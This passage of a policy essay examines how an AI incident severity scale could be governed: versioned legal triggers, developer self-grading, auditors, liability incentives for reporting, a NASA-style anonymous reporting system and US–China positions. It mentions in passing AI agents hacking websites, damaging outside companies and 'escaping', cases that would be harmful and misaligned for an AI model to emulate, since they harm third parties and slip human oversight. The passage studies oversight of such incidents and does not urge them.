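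If a law used the scale to trigger emergency powers, it could name a dated version, so that later revisions would take legal effect only after lawmakers approved them. This would slow updates to the legal trigger, but the scale's owner could still revise the working version that engineers use. The law could also grant stronger powers at higher levels, from a demand for logs to a shutdown order.

An expiry date forces officials only to decide whether to extend an emergency. WHO's recommendations lapse after three months, yet the COVID-19 emergency lasted from January 2020 to May 2023 because the organization renewed it each time, perhaps rightly. A stronger rule would require a court or legislature to approve the second renewal.

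### Companies that grade themselves

The developer will usually be the first to apply the definitions, whoever owns them, because it holds the evidence. Under the nuclear model, a developer would publish a provisional grade with its reasons, and others could dispute it. That requires the developer to release enough facts for an outsider to reach a different grade. Anthropic partly did this when it published its color ratings.

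The accord's outside auditors could check grades as well as controls, though Crowell & Moring's description of the accord mentions no such requirement. California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois already requires safety audits, so there may soon be people to do this checking. Because auditors work after the event, they could discourage a company from habitually grading its incidents too low, but they couldn't correct a grade during an incident.

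### Liability and the decision to report

If a company's AI product hacks a website, Clayton said in October, "you are responsible." Victims would welcome that position on liability, but it may discourage developers from reporting such incidents.

Suppose an agent has damaged an outside company that doesn't know the cause, and the developer would owe $20 million if it reported the incident or got caught hiding it. With a 25% chance of getting caught, staying silent would cost $5 million on average. Silence stays cheaper than reporting until the extra penalty for concealment reaches $60 million, because 25% of $80 million is $20 million. California's law on frontier models caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

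Lawmakers can encourage reporting by reducing what a company owes when it reports or by raising the penalty for concealment. If the law halved what a company owed when it reported promptly, a concealment penalty of $20 million would be enough to make reporting cost the company no more than concealment. But the victim would then lose $10 million unless an insurer or a public fund paid it, and a careless company would owe less for the harm it caused because it reported promptly.

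Companies also weigh their reputations, and insiders can reveal what a company keeps quiet. Anthropic told victims about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which the arithmetic alone would not predict. But a company that successfully stayed silent would not appear in the record.

American pilots report their mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, which can punish them. NASA removes the pilots' names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI equivalent would do well to exclude serious harm too.

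By this standard, the Super Intelligence Force is a poor recipient. One of its leaders heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating alleged harms from AI. NIST's AI center, which has no power to punish, would be a better choice, provided that it did not pass what it heard straight to regulators.

### States that will not be bound

At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposes global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes Trump as rejecting any form of "globalist" regulation and saying the United States would not allow it. China also has limits, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it cannot accept checks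 that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

These positions rule out an owner that could compel either country, at least for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump's confidence in an American lead left room for talks. An owner that only defines terms is still possible. The United States could adopt a common word for an escaped agent without submitting to anyone, much as CISA adopted FIRST's colors, and China could use the same word without showing anyone its weights.

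Refusals would also matter less to a scale run by hosts than to one run by governments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centers in many countries and could write a common scale into their contracts everywhere, even where the state had adopted none. But Chinese hosts and companies that train models on their own machines would have little reason to follow them.
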